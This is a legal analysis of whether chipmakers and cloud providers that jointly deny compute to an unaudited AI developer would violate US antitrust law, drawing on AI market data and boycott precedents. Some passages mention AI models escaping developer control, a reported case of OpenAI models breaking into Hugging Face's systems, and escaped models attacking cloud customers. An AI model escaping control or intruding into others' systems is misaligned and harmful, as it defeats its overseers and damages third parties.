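The Justice Department and the FTC opened their inquiry into collaborations among competitors in February, more than six months before Amodei's essay, so they were not responding to it. The Justice Department invited comments on whether guidance would be valuable and what it should contain, which suggests that it had not firmly decided to issue any. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) describes the aim as updated guidelines that would make the law more predictable. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and appear not to have published new guidelines by early December. N and M would gain little from new guidelines that, like the old ones, left aside a collaboration's effects on excluded rivals.

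In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that AI developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes provide different degrees of protection and oversight.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed an exemption, and some of those surveyed recommended business review letters. To get one, a company describes a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. One expert added that the agencies would need to answer promptly, and another regretted not having more confidence in the people now running the agencies. A third preferred guidance to a statute because officials can more easily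 amend or withdraw guidance when the technology changes.

That flexibility would be a drawback for suppliers in a compute pact, because officials could change their minds after N and M had cut off S.

Other respondents disagreed about whether the companies should coordinate at all. One thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing law. Another argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead. At least one was open to an exemption, and worried that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start a slippery slope. The Chamber published no names or counts, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

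### What Anthropic now asks of Congress

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill among a few congressional offices. Under the bill, as Lau and colleagues describe it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

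The draft would also override some state laws, including California's law on transparency in frontier AI. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

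Even the weaker bill would bind S whether or not S had signed anything, and a judge would decide whether to block its model. Chipmakers and cloud providers would not have to choose whom to serve. S would also be far better off than under a compute pact, because a dispute over one audit term would not come close to the threshold for blocking a model.

Amodei's November essay outlined a more ambitious law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two appear to go beyond the October draft. None of the five is an antitrust waiver, although a law on pacing might include one. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

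To enforce speed limits on AI development, the government might well need to know who was using large numbers of chips, and chipmakers and cloud providers are the obvious companies to ask. They could help enforce safety rules by reporting on their customers, without agreeing among themselves to deny anyone computing power.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken some first steps on its own, including a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset. A company does not violate Section 1 by slowing down alone. The subscribers may argue that Anthropic was carrying out the September agreement, and Anthropic could reply that it had not promised anyone a delay.

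### Restrictions on supply that already exist

Suppliers already restrict who can use their compute and how, but none of the known examples is a compute pact. Reported limits on renting AI chips to Chinese firms, for instance, are responses to US export rules. Those rules began with shipments of hardware, and at first it was less clear how they applied to a Chinese firm that rented chips in another country. A cautious cloud company might turn such a customer away, and several might do so at about the same time.

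Similar refusals by cloud companies are weak evidence of an agreement, even if they look like a joint refusal from the outside, because each company has its own reason to avoid breaking export law. The legal position would change if the companies had met and agreed to refuse customers whom the rules allowed them to serve.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that the company had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, though Microsoft failed to move the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The alleged restriction was between one supplier and one customer, and it limited where OpenAI could get compute without cutting it off entirely. The dismissal would therefore be of little use to chipmakers who had agreed with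 each other to refuse S.

Nvidia's reported practice is the most relevant to S. Press reports say Nvidia approves which customers some cloud companies may serve, but Nvidia has denied it. If the reports are accurate, Nvidia sets terms for its own buyers, much as N would by forbidding cloud X to rent to S. The reports would not show that Nvidia had made an agreement with another chipmaker.

They could still cause problems for a compute pact. If a large chipmaker can impose conditions by itself, S could ask why N needed M's agreement before imposing a safety condition. N would probably have to answer that S could otherwise have bought its chips from M. That is a good practical reason for a joint refusal, but S's ability to buy from M is also the competition that Section 1 is supposed to protect.

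## How a court would classify a compute pact today

A judge classifying a compute pact would probably ask first whether the suppliers had agreed on anything, and then whether their agreement had the features the Supreme Court listed in Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985). Several of the answers depend on how much compute the group controls, whether S could manage without it, and who would profit if S could not. Estimates of the real market from 2025 and 2026 are fairly close to the worked example's figures.

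### Who owns the compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google alone has about 25%, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while all Chinese customers together have about 5%. Epoch AI reports that the five companies' share grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

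All of them except Meta are major cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon received 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is close to the 65% of rentable compute that clouds X, Y and Z hold in the example. Neither measure is quite what a court would need, because Epoch AI counts chips that owners keep for their own use, and the spending figures include storage and computing unrelated to AI.

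Nvidia supplies most of the AI compute that the large owners other than Google have bought. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. On those figures, Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and supply has grown quickly since. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

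Google's competitors have become customers for its TPUs. In one week of October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud provider other than Google to offer them (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic's IPO filing that month showed roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to TPUs. Its contracts for TPUs and GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia makes, total about $800 billion (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

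Suppliers could use these figures to argue that Nvidia has a serious competitor, so no chipmaker controls access to compute. S could reply that the competitor is Google, which develops the Gemini models. A startup that Nvidia turned away would have to ask a company it competes with for chips.

Developers could also own their compute, but so far most rent it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Both are reportedly interested in owning more, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If S owned its chips, cloud companies could not cut off its access to them, but S would still have to buy them from chipmakers N and M.

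### Why a part-owner might want S gone

Ownership links between cloud providers and AI developers are common. *Cloud service-AI partnerships* (Weber and Levesque, 2025) describes an FTC study of three partnerships, each linking Google, Amazon or Microsoft with Anthropic or OpenAI. Jing, who worked on that study, says the FTC found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic were in effect tied to the developers' commitments to spend on the investors' cloud services.

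Suppose that cloud X would earn $100 million a year in profit by renting compute to S. If S closed, its customers would move to the signatories, which would earn an extra $600 million in profit. Half of that would go to a developer in which X owns 30%. X's share would be $90 million, so driving S out would leave it $10 million worse off. If X owned the whole developer, it would gain $300 million, or $200 million after subtracting the lost profit from S. In general, X profits from S's exit if its share of the developer's extra profit exceeds what it would have earned from S.

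This calculation assumes that S closes. If X refuses alone, S can rent from Y, and X loses $100 million with no gain. So a cloud provider with a large enough stake would have a commercial reason to want the other providers to refuse S too. That kind of reason makes judges suspicious of a safety explanation.

A chipmaker that owns no part of any developer would simply lose its sales to S. It would probably prefer more developers, since they would bid against each other for its chips and make it less dependent on a few large customers. Its claim to be acting for safety is therefore easier to believe. But it is unclear whether any large chipmaker fits this description. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, and Jing argues that this gives it an incentive to favour them when chips are scarce, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence that it has done so.

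A cloud provider's stake in an AI developer does not prove that the provider would exclude anyone. Barnett (2026) discusses the theory that a company can use power in one market to gain power in another, along with criticism of that theory. A standard criticism is that a company with power over an input can charge a high price for it, and may earn more that way than by destroying a customer. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with compute in a deal worth $45 billion, even though xAI's and Anthropic's models compete directly. A cloud provider could cite that deal as evidence that suppliers often prefer selling to a rival over driving it out of the market.

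### How much compute S could still rent

Let c be the share of rentable compute owned by clouds in the pact, and k the share of chips whose makers forbid every cloud from renting them to S. If every cloud has the same mix of chips, S can still rent (1 − c) × (1 − k) of that compute.

If all five suppliers in the example join, S can use only 3.5% of compute. Only 35% of compute is outside the three clouds, and a tenth of that runs on chips from makers other than N and M.

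The example gives only a combined share of 90% for N and M. The table is based on the assumption that N makes 70% of the chips and M makes 20%.

| Who joins | Clouds open to S | Chips open to S | Compute S can still rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only M | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Only X, Y and Z | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| X, Y, Z and M | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| Only N and M | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| X, Y, Z, N and M | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |

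If only M joined, S would hardly be affected, and the main effect would be that M lost customers to N. If M were the larger chipmaker, with 70%, its refusal alone would leave S with 30%. The two chipmakers together can do more damage than the three clouds together, because their restriction applies in every cloud. To enforce it, however, they have to make every cloud promise not to rent their chips to S and check that it keeps the promise.

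The 3.5% figure depends on the assumed mix of chips. S could rent 10% of the total if all the chips from other makers were in the smaller clouds, and nothing if they were all in X, Y and Z. The second case is somewhat more realistic, because large clouds that design chips tend to keep many of them in their own data centres, as Google has.

S might not get all of that 3.5%, since other customers would already be renting some of it. Even if it did, it would be well behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. But Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 3.5% of today's capacity is about as much as the whole world had a little under three years ago. S could build a respectable model with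 it, but probably not one that would worry the signatories.

The law sets no fixed percentage at which foreclosure becomes unlawful. In its 2001 decision against Microsoft, a federal appeals court in Washington said that exclusive contracts usually have to close off roughly 40% or 50% of a market to violate Section 1. A pact among the three cloud providers would close off 65%, which exceeds that threshold, and a pact between the two chipmakers would exceed it easily. M alone would fall below it if it had only 20% of the market.

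### Version A: the signatories press the suppliers

In version A, the five signatory developers get the suppliers to cut S off. S would have to prove an agreement among the developers, an agreement between them and the suppliers, or preferably both. The safety pact alone would not be enough if it only bound the signatories to test their own models. Emails in which they planned a joint approach to the cloud providers would be much better evidence. If only one developer had complained to one cloud provider, the per se rule on boycotts would not apply to the resulting deal under *NYNEX*.

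The remaining questions mostly favour S. The developers compete directly with it, and they would be persuading suppliers to withhold something it needs. Their market power is less certain, because it comes from their importance as customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so clouds have plenty of other business. But a cloud that rents a quarter of its chips to one developer would take that developer's threat to leave seriously. If the clouds gave in, the effect on S would show that the developers had enough market power.

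The developers would also struggle to explain how the boycott made the market more efficient. Audits might improve their own models, but the developers can audit those whether or not S has chips.

A court would therefore most likely apply the per se rule. The developers' best response would be that they wanted S to accept an audit and stay in business, and that S could end the boycott at any time by agreeing to one term. A court in the Ninth Circuit might take this seriously, because courts there consider whether an agreement's only purpose is to disadvantage the target. But the dress manufacturers lost even though their boycott also ended for any shop that agreed to their terms.

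### Version B: the suppliers agree among themselves

In Version B, the suppliers have clearly made an agreement, and they compete with each other. The chipmakers and the clouds are better considered separately, because S is only a customer of the chipmakers, N and M, but competes with developers that the clouds own or part-own.

If N and M acted without the clouds, S could show that they had market power and had cut it off from something essential, but not that they were trying to weaken a competitor. The lack of that aim was enough for the Ninth Circuit not to apply the per se rule to the two missile makers, and the Supreme Court gave it similar weight in the Indiana dentists case. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to N and M.

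This might not mean a long trial, because courts sometimes use a shortened test called a quick look. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the test suits cases where "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could conclude that an arrangement would harm customers and markets. S would say that two sellers with 90% of a market who agree not to compete for a customer fit that description. N and M would say that a safety restriction on chips is new, so its effects are not obvious. They have a fair point, but the Court ruled against the dentists, who had also agreed to withhold something their customers wanted, without needing a detailed study of the market.

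S could still argue for the per se rule by describing the agreement as a restraint on competition between N and M. They normally compete over the terms on which they sell chips, and a customer who dislikes an audit could buy from whichever of them did not require one. An agreement to impose the same audit ends that competition, whether or not S competes with either of them. A judge who saw the audit as part of the price might treat the agreement almost like price-fixing.

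Clouds X, Y and Z are in a worse position than chipmakers N and M. A cloud that wholly owns a signatory is in practice a competitor of S. One that owns 10% of a signatory might persuade a court that its main business is renting out computing power, but it would have to answer the argument that its stake might let it profit from the boycott. If the clouds organised the boycott and N and M knowingly joined, the chipmakers might also lose the advantage of not competing with S. The Fifth Circuit upheld per se liability against a steelmaker that had joined its customers' boycott, even though the victim was a distributor and not another steelmaker.

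A court is therefore more likely than not to apply the per se rule to an agreement that included the clouds, especially in the Fifth Circuit. The clouds have one good argument against this, which is that the agreement protects their security. A cloud has an ordinary business reason not to host a developer whose models might break into its other customers' systems, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's. Each cloud could refuse such a developer independently, but a model that escaped from Y's data centre could attack X's, so X also has some reason to care whom Y accepts. This is a much better efficiency argument than preventing catastrophes in general, because security improves the service that the clouds sell. The clouds would need evidence that S's models posed such a risk and that the audit would detect it.

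### Version C: suppliers serve only certified developers

In version C, a jointly run body certifies developers, and the suppliers agree to serve only those it has certified. Again, S could easily prove an agreement. S would not need to show that the suppliers had discussed S by name, since the Court in *Silver* treated a promise to follow future decisions as sufficient.

The suppliers also still compete with one another, and the pact as a whole has market power and controls something S needs. The involvement of S's competitors might change, however. If the signatories and the clouds chose the auditors, S could compare the auditing body to the committee that judged Radiant's gas burner. If people with no stake in any developer ran the body, the suppliers could argue that S's competitors had no influence over the decision.

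They should also consider who sees the audit results. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies economic policy, says that partnerships between cloud providers and developers already give the providers sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. Jing points out that a compute provider can learn about a customer's training schedule, model design choices and research priorities. If the certifying body passed S's audit report to X, and X part-owned a competitor of S, S would have a good commercial reason to refuse the audit.

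The efficiency argument is stronger here than in versions A and B. A single audit could replace five, and its common criteria would be something developers could prepare for and buyers could understand. Felstead considers a related scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and pauses work if the auditor reports that any of them has failed a test. He thinks there could be a "colourable argument" for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests were objective and left no room for discretion. The scheme would still restrain competition, because one developer's failed test would stop another's work.

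Felstead also suggests that such an auditor might count as a standard-setting authority. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as amended in 2004, applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards when they are engaged in that activity. The certifying body might benefit from this when writing its criteria. It is much less clear that the suppliers would benefit when agreeing to withhold chips from everyone who fails to meet those criteria, since a standard can exist without a boycott to enforce it.

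If the body were independent and its tests objective, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, though this is less certain than the result for N and M acting alone. S's lawyers would rely on the broader reading of *Radiant Burners*, under which even fair tests would not have saved the refusal to supply gas. They would add that suppliers controlling 96.5% of compute easily meet the Court's 1985 test of market power or exclusive access, and that only a plausible efficiency justification would then prevent the per se rule from applying.

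### Version D: each supplier decides alone

In version D, a body publishes safety criteria and each supplier decides for itself how to treat a developer that does not meet them. If that description is accurate, there is no agreement, so neither the per se rule nor the rule of reason applies, even if S ends up with no chips.

The Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* supports this view. The hotels in the case used the same software to get room price recommendations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court found no actionable agreement because the hotels had neither pooled confidential information nor bound themselves to follow the recommendations. A safety body would resemble the software if it gave every supplier the same public criteria and did not care whether they used them.

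*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that even the ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown do not object to companies deciding individually to slow down for safety. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Chipmaker N could say that it exercised individual accountability when it turned S away.

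The main danger for suppliers is that a court may not believe they acted alone. Hovenkamp describes "hub and spoke" cartels, in which a manager makes a separate agreement with each member and the members need not talk to each other. If the safety body told one cloud provider that a second was about to drop a developer, and then told the second the same about the first, the body would start to look like a hub. The developer would also point to the profit each provider gave up by refusing to supply it as evidence that they had agreed to do so.

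Suppliers might answer that they had better uses for their chips. Demand for the best AI chips substantially exceeds supply, according to Jing, so a cloud provider that turns S away may be able to rent the same chips to someone else the next day. In that case, refusing S costs the provider almost nothing, so the refusal is weak evidence of a secret agreement. This defense would be weaker if chips were plentiful, or if all five suppliers had refused S in the same week.

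S could try Section 2 against a single supplier instead. Jing discusses *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court held a company liable for ending a long cooperation with a smaller competitor. In 2004, however, *Trinko* made such claims much harder to win. As she reads the law now, S would have to show that the supplier had given up profitable business and that only a plan to harm competitors could explain it. N does not compete with S, and it could point to the safety criteria as another explanation, so S would most likely lose. (The Justice Department was reportedly investigating Nvidia for monopolistic practices in 2025, so a dominant chipmaker might still want legal advice first.)

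### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Lawyers and scholars have written much more about AI developers cooperating with each other than about suppliers refusing to serve one of them. The closest published argument to S's case concerns access to a model. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a preview to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike, so that they could repair important software before attackers found the same flaws.

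Singh argues that the project could violate Section 1 because members exchange technical information and have made what she calls a collective decision to keep data and best practices from outsiders. She thinks a court could treat that decision as a concerted refusal to deal, possibly one that is illegal per se. Google could secure its browser while competing browser makers remained exposed, and CrowdStrike would have an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

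Singh identifies a real competitive advantage but probably overstates the risk that the per se rule would apply. Anthropic made the model and could have kept it to itself. If it alone chose who received access, it also decided alone to refuse everyone else, as in version D, even though it had agreements with 40 other companies. Singh does not describe a promise by Google or CrowdStrike to keep anyone else from getting the model. Her case would be much stronger if existing members had a say in admitting their competitors, as the Associated Press's members did, or if they had agreed not to share security fixes that each had found separately.

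A compute pact would be harder to defend than Project Glasswing in two ways. N and M would be withdrawing an ordinary product that they would otherwise have sold to S, whereas Anthropic gave some companies a new tool. Anthropic also did not have to persuade a competitor to withhold a similar tool. But a judge might have more sympathy for smaller security firms than for S, because those firms had not refused any safety condition.

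Singh also suspects that warnings about danger can serve as marketing. She cites OpenAI, which held back its GPT-2 model as potentially too dangerous, then released it without the large-scale harm it had feared. A court could ask whether a supplier's fear of S also serves as marketing. As a remedy, Singh proposes a business review letter, in which the Justice Department could examine how long exclusive access should last, what members may use it for, and whether the security reasons justify the restriction. The department quickly issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic to companies cooperating to supply medicines and protective equipment. Those companies wanted to get more products to customers, so the letters are weak precedent for an agreement to supply less.

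Other commentators worry more about useful cooperation that never happens. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from legal uncertainty occurs when companies narrow, delay or abandon a project before any enforcer has challenged it. This is a good reason to clarify the rules on joint safety tests, but a weaker argument for leniency towards a compute pact, because the pact harms a firm that has not agreed to it.

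Two lawyers quoted in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* do not expect courts to invent a new antitrust framework for AI. One of them, Satia, thinks risks can emerge when a collaboration goes beyond its narrow purpose and involves "control over bottleneck inputs". Chips are one such input.

### Version C under the rule of reason

Version D may fall outside Section 1, but it does not commit suppliers to anything. Of the versions that do commit them, version C has the best chance of avoiding the per se rule if an independent body does the certifying. Suppose version C does avoid that rule, and that N, M, X, Y and Z have all joined.

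S would first have to define a market. The OECD describes several in the compute supply chain, in which some companies design and make chips, others build them into servers and run data centres, and cloud providers sell the resulting compute to developers. S would probably choose rentable compute suitable for training large models, because it could use the 96.5% figure there. The suppliers would want a wider market, including older chips and compute that developers own. They could add that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, although much of the rest belongs to companies that use it themselves and may not want to rent it out.

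S would then have to show that the pact harmed competition and not just S. In the compute market, it could argue that developers who used to choose between suppliers with different safety terms now face the same terms everywhere. In the market for AI models, it could look for customers who paid the signatories more after S lost its chips, or who wanted a feature that only S offered. Evidence that other startups accepted the audit only because they feared losing their compute would help S in both markets.

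The suppliers would reply that five signatories still compete fiercely, and that losing one startup makes no measurable difference. That argument could well succeed if S were small and its product ordinary, but it would be less convincing if S had been growing quickly or charging much less than the signatories. Another unaudited startup could not take S's place, since the pact would apply to it too. S would probably get past this step with good evidence about prices or customers, but might fail with only the foreclosure figure.

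The suppliers would next need to show that the pact helps competition. Because of the engineers' case, they probably could not argue that it saves lives. They could argue that a shared audit costs less than separate ones, helps businesses compare models, and protects clouds from models that escape. Any of these might be enough if the suppliers had data to support it. Cost savings would be the easiest to measure but also the easiest for S to dismiss, since the suppliers could share an audit without agreeing to refuse developers who declined it.

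S could then win by proving that a milder restriction would bring the same benefits. The obvious candidate is to let S keep its chips and train its model, but have the certifying body test the model before S sells it. If S refused or failed the test, the body would publish that fact and buyers could decide what to do. This would preserve most of the benefits that a court is likely to count, because businesses would learn as much about the model as they would under the pact, and the body could still use the same tests for everyone.

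Naranjo, the other lawyer quoted by PYMNTS, recommends limiting exclusive arrangements by duration, product, customer segment or use. Suppliers could also limit a refusal in these ways. They could refuse only training runs above a certain size, or refuse them for three months while S arranged an audit, and keep renting S the compute it needed to serve existing customers. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of this went to research and development, and that less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. A developer with a similar budget would lose most of its compute under a ban on training, but it could stay in business and keep its customers.

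Supporters of the pact reasonably object that testing before release comes too late for some dangers. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, for example, and would not stop someone from stealing an unreleased model.

Acting earlier mostly benefits public safety, not competition. S only has to match the benefits that count under the rule of reason, so the judge may have to disregard the reason supporters prefer a compute pact to release testing. The suppliers' best response would be to return to the argument about cloud security, because an accident during training could damage a service that they sell to other customers. S would then propose that the cloud providers run its models on isolated machines, and the suppliers would have to explain why that was not enough.

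## Whether open admission criteria would cure the problem

The suppliers in version C could publish their conditions, apply them to every developer and promise to serve any that meets them. The pact would then look more like the Associated Press after its 1940s court order, which let AP reject newspapers as long as it ignored whether they competed with its members. Three later cases, on house sales, credit cards and electrical conduit, deal with conditions of entry in more detail. They are quite a good guide to writing admission criteria for compute, but they give less reason to think that good criteria would be enough.

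### The brokers' shared listings

In 1967 eight real estate brokers in Columbus, Georgia, founded Realty Multi-List to pool their listings of houses for sale. Any member could show a buyer a house that another member had listed, and the two members split the commission. The service helped sellers reach more buyers and let buyers see more houses without visiting every office. One member said his firm's sales doubled in the year after it joined. By 1976 the service had more than 45 member firms, including the vast majority of the county's active residential brokers, and no other listing service was left in the county.

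Members could not show outsiders the listing book. At first, a broker who wanted to join needed 85% of the members' votes. After the Justice Department objected, the listing service replaced the vote with written criteria. An applicant needed a Georgia broker's licence, an office open during customary business hours, and "a favorable credit report and business reputation". The applicant also had to buy a share in the service at a price the directors set. The government sued anyway, and the trial judge approved the criteria.

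Judge Goldberg, in *United States v. Realty Multi-List, Inc* (1980), reversed that decision for the Fifth Circuit. He declined to apply the per se rule, because the service made the housing market work better and might need some membership rules to do so. But he held that a court could condemn a membership rule on its face, without proof that it had harmed anyone. His test has three parts:

1. The organisation must have enough market power that outsiders cannot compete effectively on equal terms.
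2. If it does, each rule must serve a legitimate competitive need of the organisation.
3. The rule must also be reasonably necessary to meet that need, and narrowly tailored to it.

A rule that passes may still fail under a full rule-of-reason inquiry, and a rejected applicant can still complain that members applied it unfairly.

The second part is harder for a compute pact to meet than it first appears. Goldberg held that a listing service could not justify exclusion by a general concern about brokers' competence and professionalism, and cited the engineers' case. But he accepted that members may need some assurance about each other, because a broker who lists a house is legally responsible for what other members do when they show it. The cloud providers' argument that startup S's models might attack their other customers fits this narrower concern, whereas a worry about harm to the public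 is more like the general concern he rejected.

### Three rules that failed

The credit and reputation rule failed mainly because nobody had defined its terms. One director testified that each man's conscience had to define a good reputation. Another wanted "a fellow that I don't mind coming into my house". The credit reports the directors consulted covered applicants' marital status and drinking habits, and the service did not tell rejected applicants why it had turned them down. Goldberg thought the rule would let members exclude a broker who paid bills slowly but had never defaulted, or one who seemed not aggressive enough. A national association of realtors had defined the same terms much more objectively, and he said its version would have raised a harder question. A requirement that AI developers be "responsible" or have a good safety culture would have the same defect.

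Georgia also licensed brokers and disciplined dishonest ones. Goldberg thought the service could still set its own standards, but it would have to show either that it needed more protection than the state provided or that the state did not enforce its rules. A law on AI audits would therefore weaken the case for a compute pact. If Congress or California required an audit, private suppliers would find it harder to justify a stricter one, and S could tell them to report any violation to the regulator.

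The service argued that the office-hours rule ensured that members brought in listings and were available to negotiate. Goldberg replied that a broker who worked evenings and weekends might be very active, and might suit clients with day jobs. The service could ask members for telephone numbers and penalise those who neglected their listings, without excluding everyone who worked part-time. He drew on Justice Mosk's 1976 decision for the California Supreme Court that a county board of realtors had violated state antitrust law by admitting only people who worked primarily in real estate and denying others its listings. A pact that admitted only developers with a 50-person safety department would be open to the same objection, since a small developer might do the necessary work some other way.

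The price of a share had risen from $200 to $3,000 before the service lowered it to $1,000 during negotiations with the government. Goldberg did not decide whether $1,000 was too much. He objected that the directors could set any price, and so could keep competitors out. He relied on the St. Louis terminals case in saying that the service could charge a new member the cost of getting it started and a fair share of the cost of maintaining and developing the service, including reasonable reserves.

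The service had excluded only one broker under these criteria, and said it had never used the office-hours rule against part-timers. Neither point helped the service, because Goldberg read the Sherman Act as covering the power to exclude as well as its use. But his conclusions were conditional, and he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider, among other things, whether the service had enough market power for the test to apply.

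Suppliers with 96.5% of rentable compute could hardly dispute that they have enough of it. They might point to the remaining 3.5%, but another source helps an outsider only if it is a good substitute. In a case about an Atlanta listing service, the Justice Department alleged that brokers needed access to that service to compete in the north of the city, although another service covered an area mostly to the east and south. S could similarly argue that a few older chips in a small data centre are no substitute for the ones it has lost.

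### Why Visa could keep Sears out

In 1988 a bank owned by the retailer Sears applied to join Visa USA, a joint venture through which about 6,000 financial institutions issued Visa cards. Sears already issued the Discover card, which competed with Visa. Visa's board responded with a bylaw that barred any applicant issuing Discover, American Express or any other card the board considered competitive. Two years later Sears bought the assets of a failed savings bank in Utah, including its Visa membership, and ordered 1.5 million Visa cards. Visa found out by accident, stopped the printing and invoked the bylaw. Sears sued, and a jury found in its favour.

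On its face, the bylaw was much worse than the brokers' rules. It named competitors and let the board add more, which is close to what the AP order had forbidden. Visa also did not generally object to members with rival cards, since Citicorp was a member even though Citibank issued Diners Club. Yet the Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Moore, overturned the verdict in *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc.* (1994).

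The main difference was that Sears did not need Visa. It had issued about 24 million Discover cards, more cards than any member bank had issued. There was no evidence that it needed Visa's help to launch a new low-cost card, or that the bylaw had raised prices or reduced output. Visa and MasterCard together had about 72% of the market, but Moore looked for market power among the individual banks because each set its own interest rates and fees. The largest, Citicorp, had about 22%.

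Moore also accepted that Visa's members could protect what they had built. Sears had done nothing to create Visa's brand or processing system and had chosen to compete with Visa, so admitting it would let it free-ride on the members' work. He contrasted this with St. Louis, where the railroads had mostly combined existing facilities, and with AP, whose newsgathering nobody could duplicate. He quoted a 1988 Justice Department policy that some selectivity makes joint ventures more worthwhile. Under it, the department would generally worry about an exclusion only if the exclusion had no reasonable basis in the venture's efficient operation and the outsider could not compete without access in a market where the members were exercising market power.

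This decision might help suppliers because it upheld a rule aimed openly at competitors. But S has no chips of its own to use instead, so it is in a much weaker position than Sears was. S would also pay for the compute it used, so it is hard to see what it would get for free. The free-riding argument would be stronger if the signatories had paid for a shared testing facility and S wanted to use it without contributing.

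The Visa bylaw also governed who could join, and did not bar member banks from doing other business with Sears. In 2003 a different appeals court held that Visa and MasterCard had violated Section 1 with rules that barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. A promise by clouds X, Y and Z not to rent chips to S would likewise restrict members' dealings, so it is more like those rules than like the bylaw that Moore upheld.

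### How steel makers won a safety vote

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Many insurers, inspectors and contractors also reject products the code does not allow. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. A company called Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which was more flexible and cheaper to install, and proposed that the next edition allow it too. There was some scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires.

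One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

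A jury agreed that they had broken no rule, and found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still held Allied liable under the rule of reason and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied argued that it was immune, because companies may jointly lobby governments even for laws that hurt their competitors, and governments usually adopted the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. Justice Brennan wrote that the association was a private body, that many of its members had a financial interest in the result, and that following its rules did not protect Allied if those rules failed to stop such members from biasing the process. The dissenters thought that lobbying a body whose codes routinely become law deserved the same protection as lobbying a legislature.

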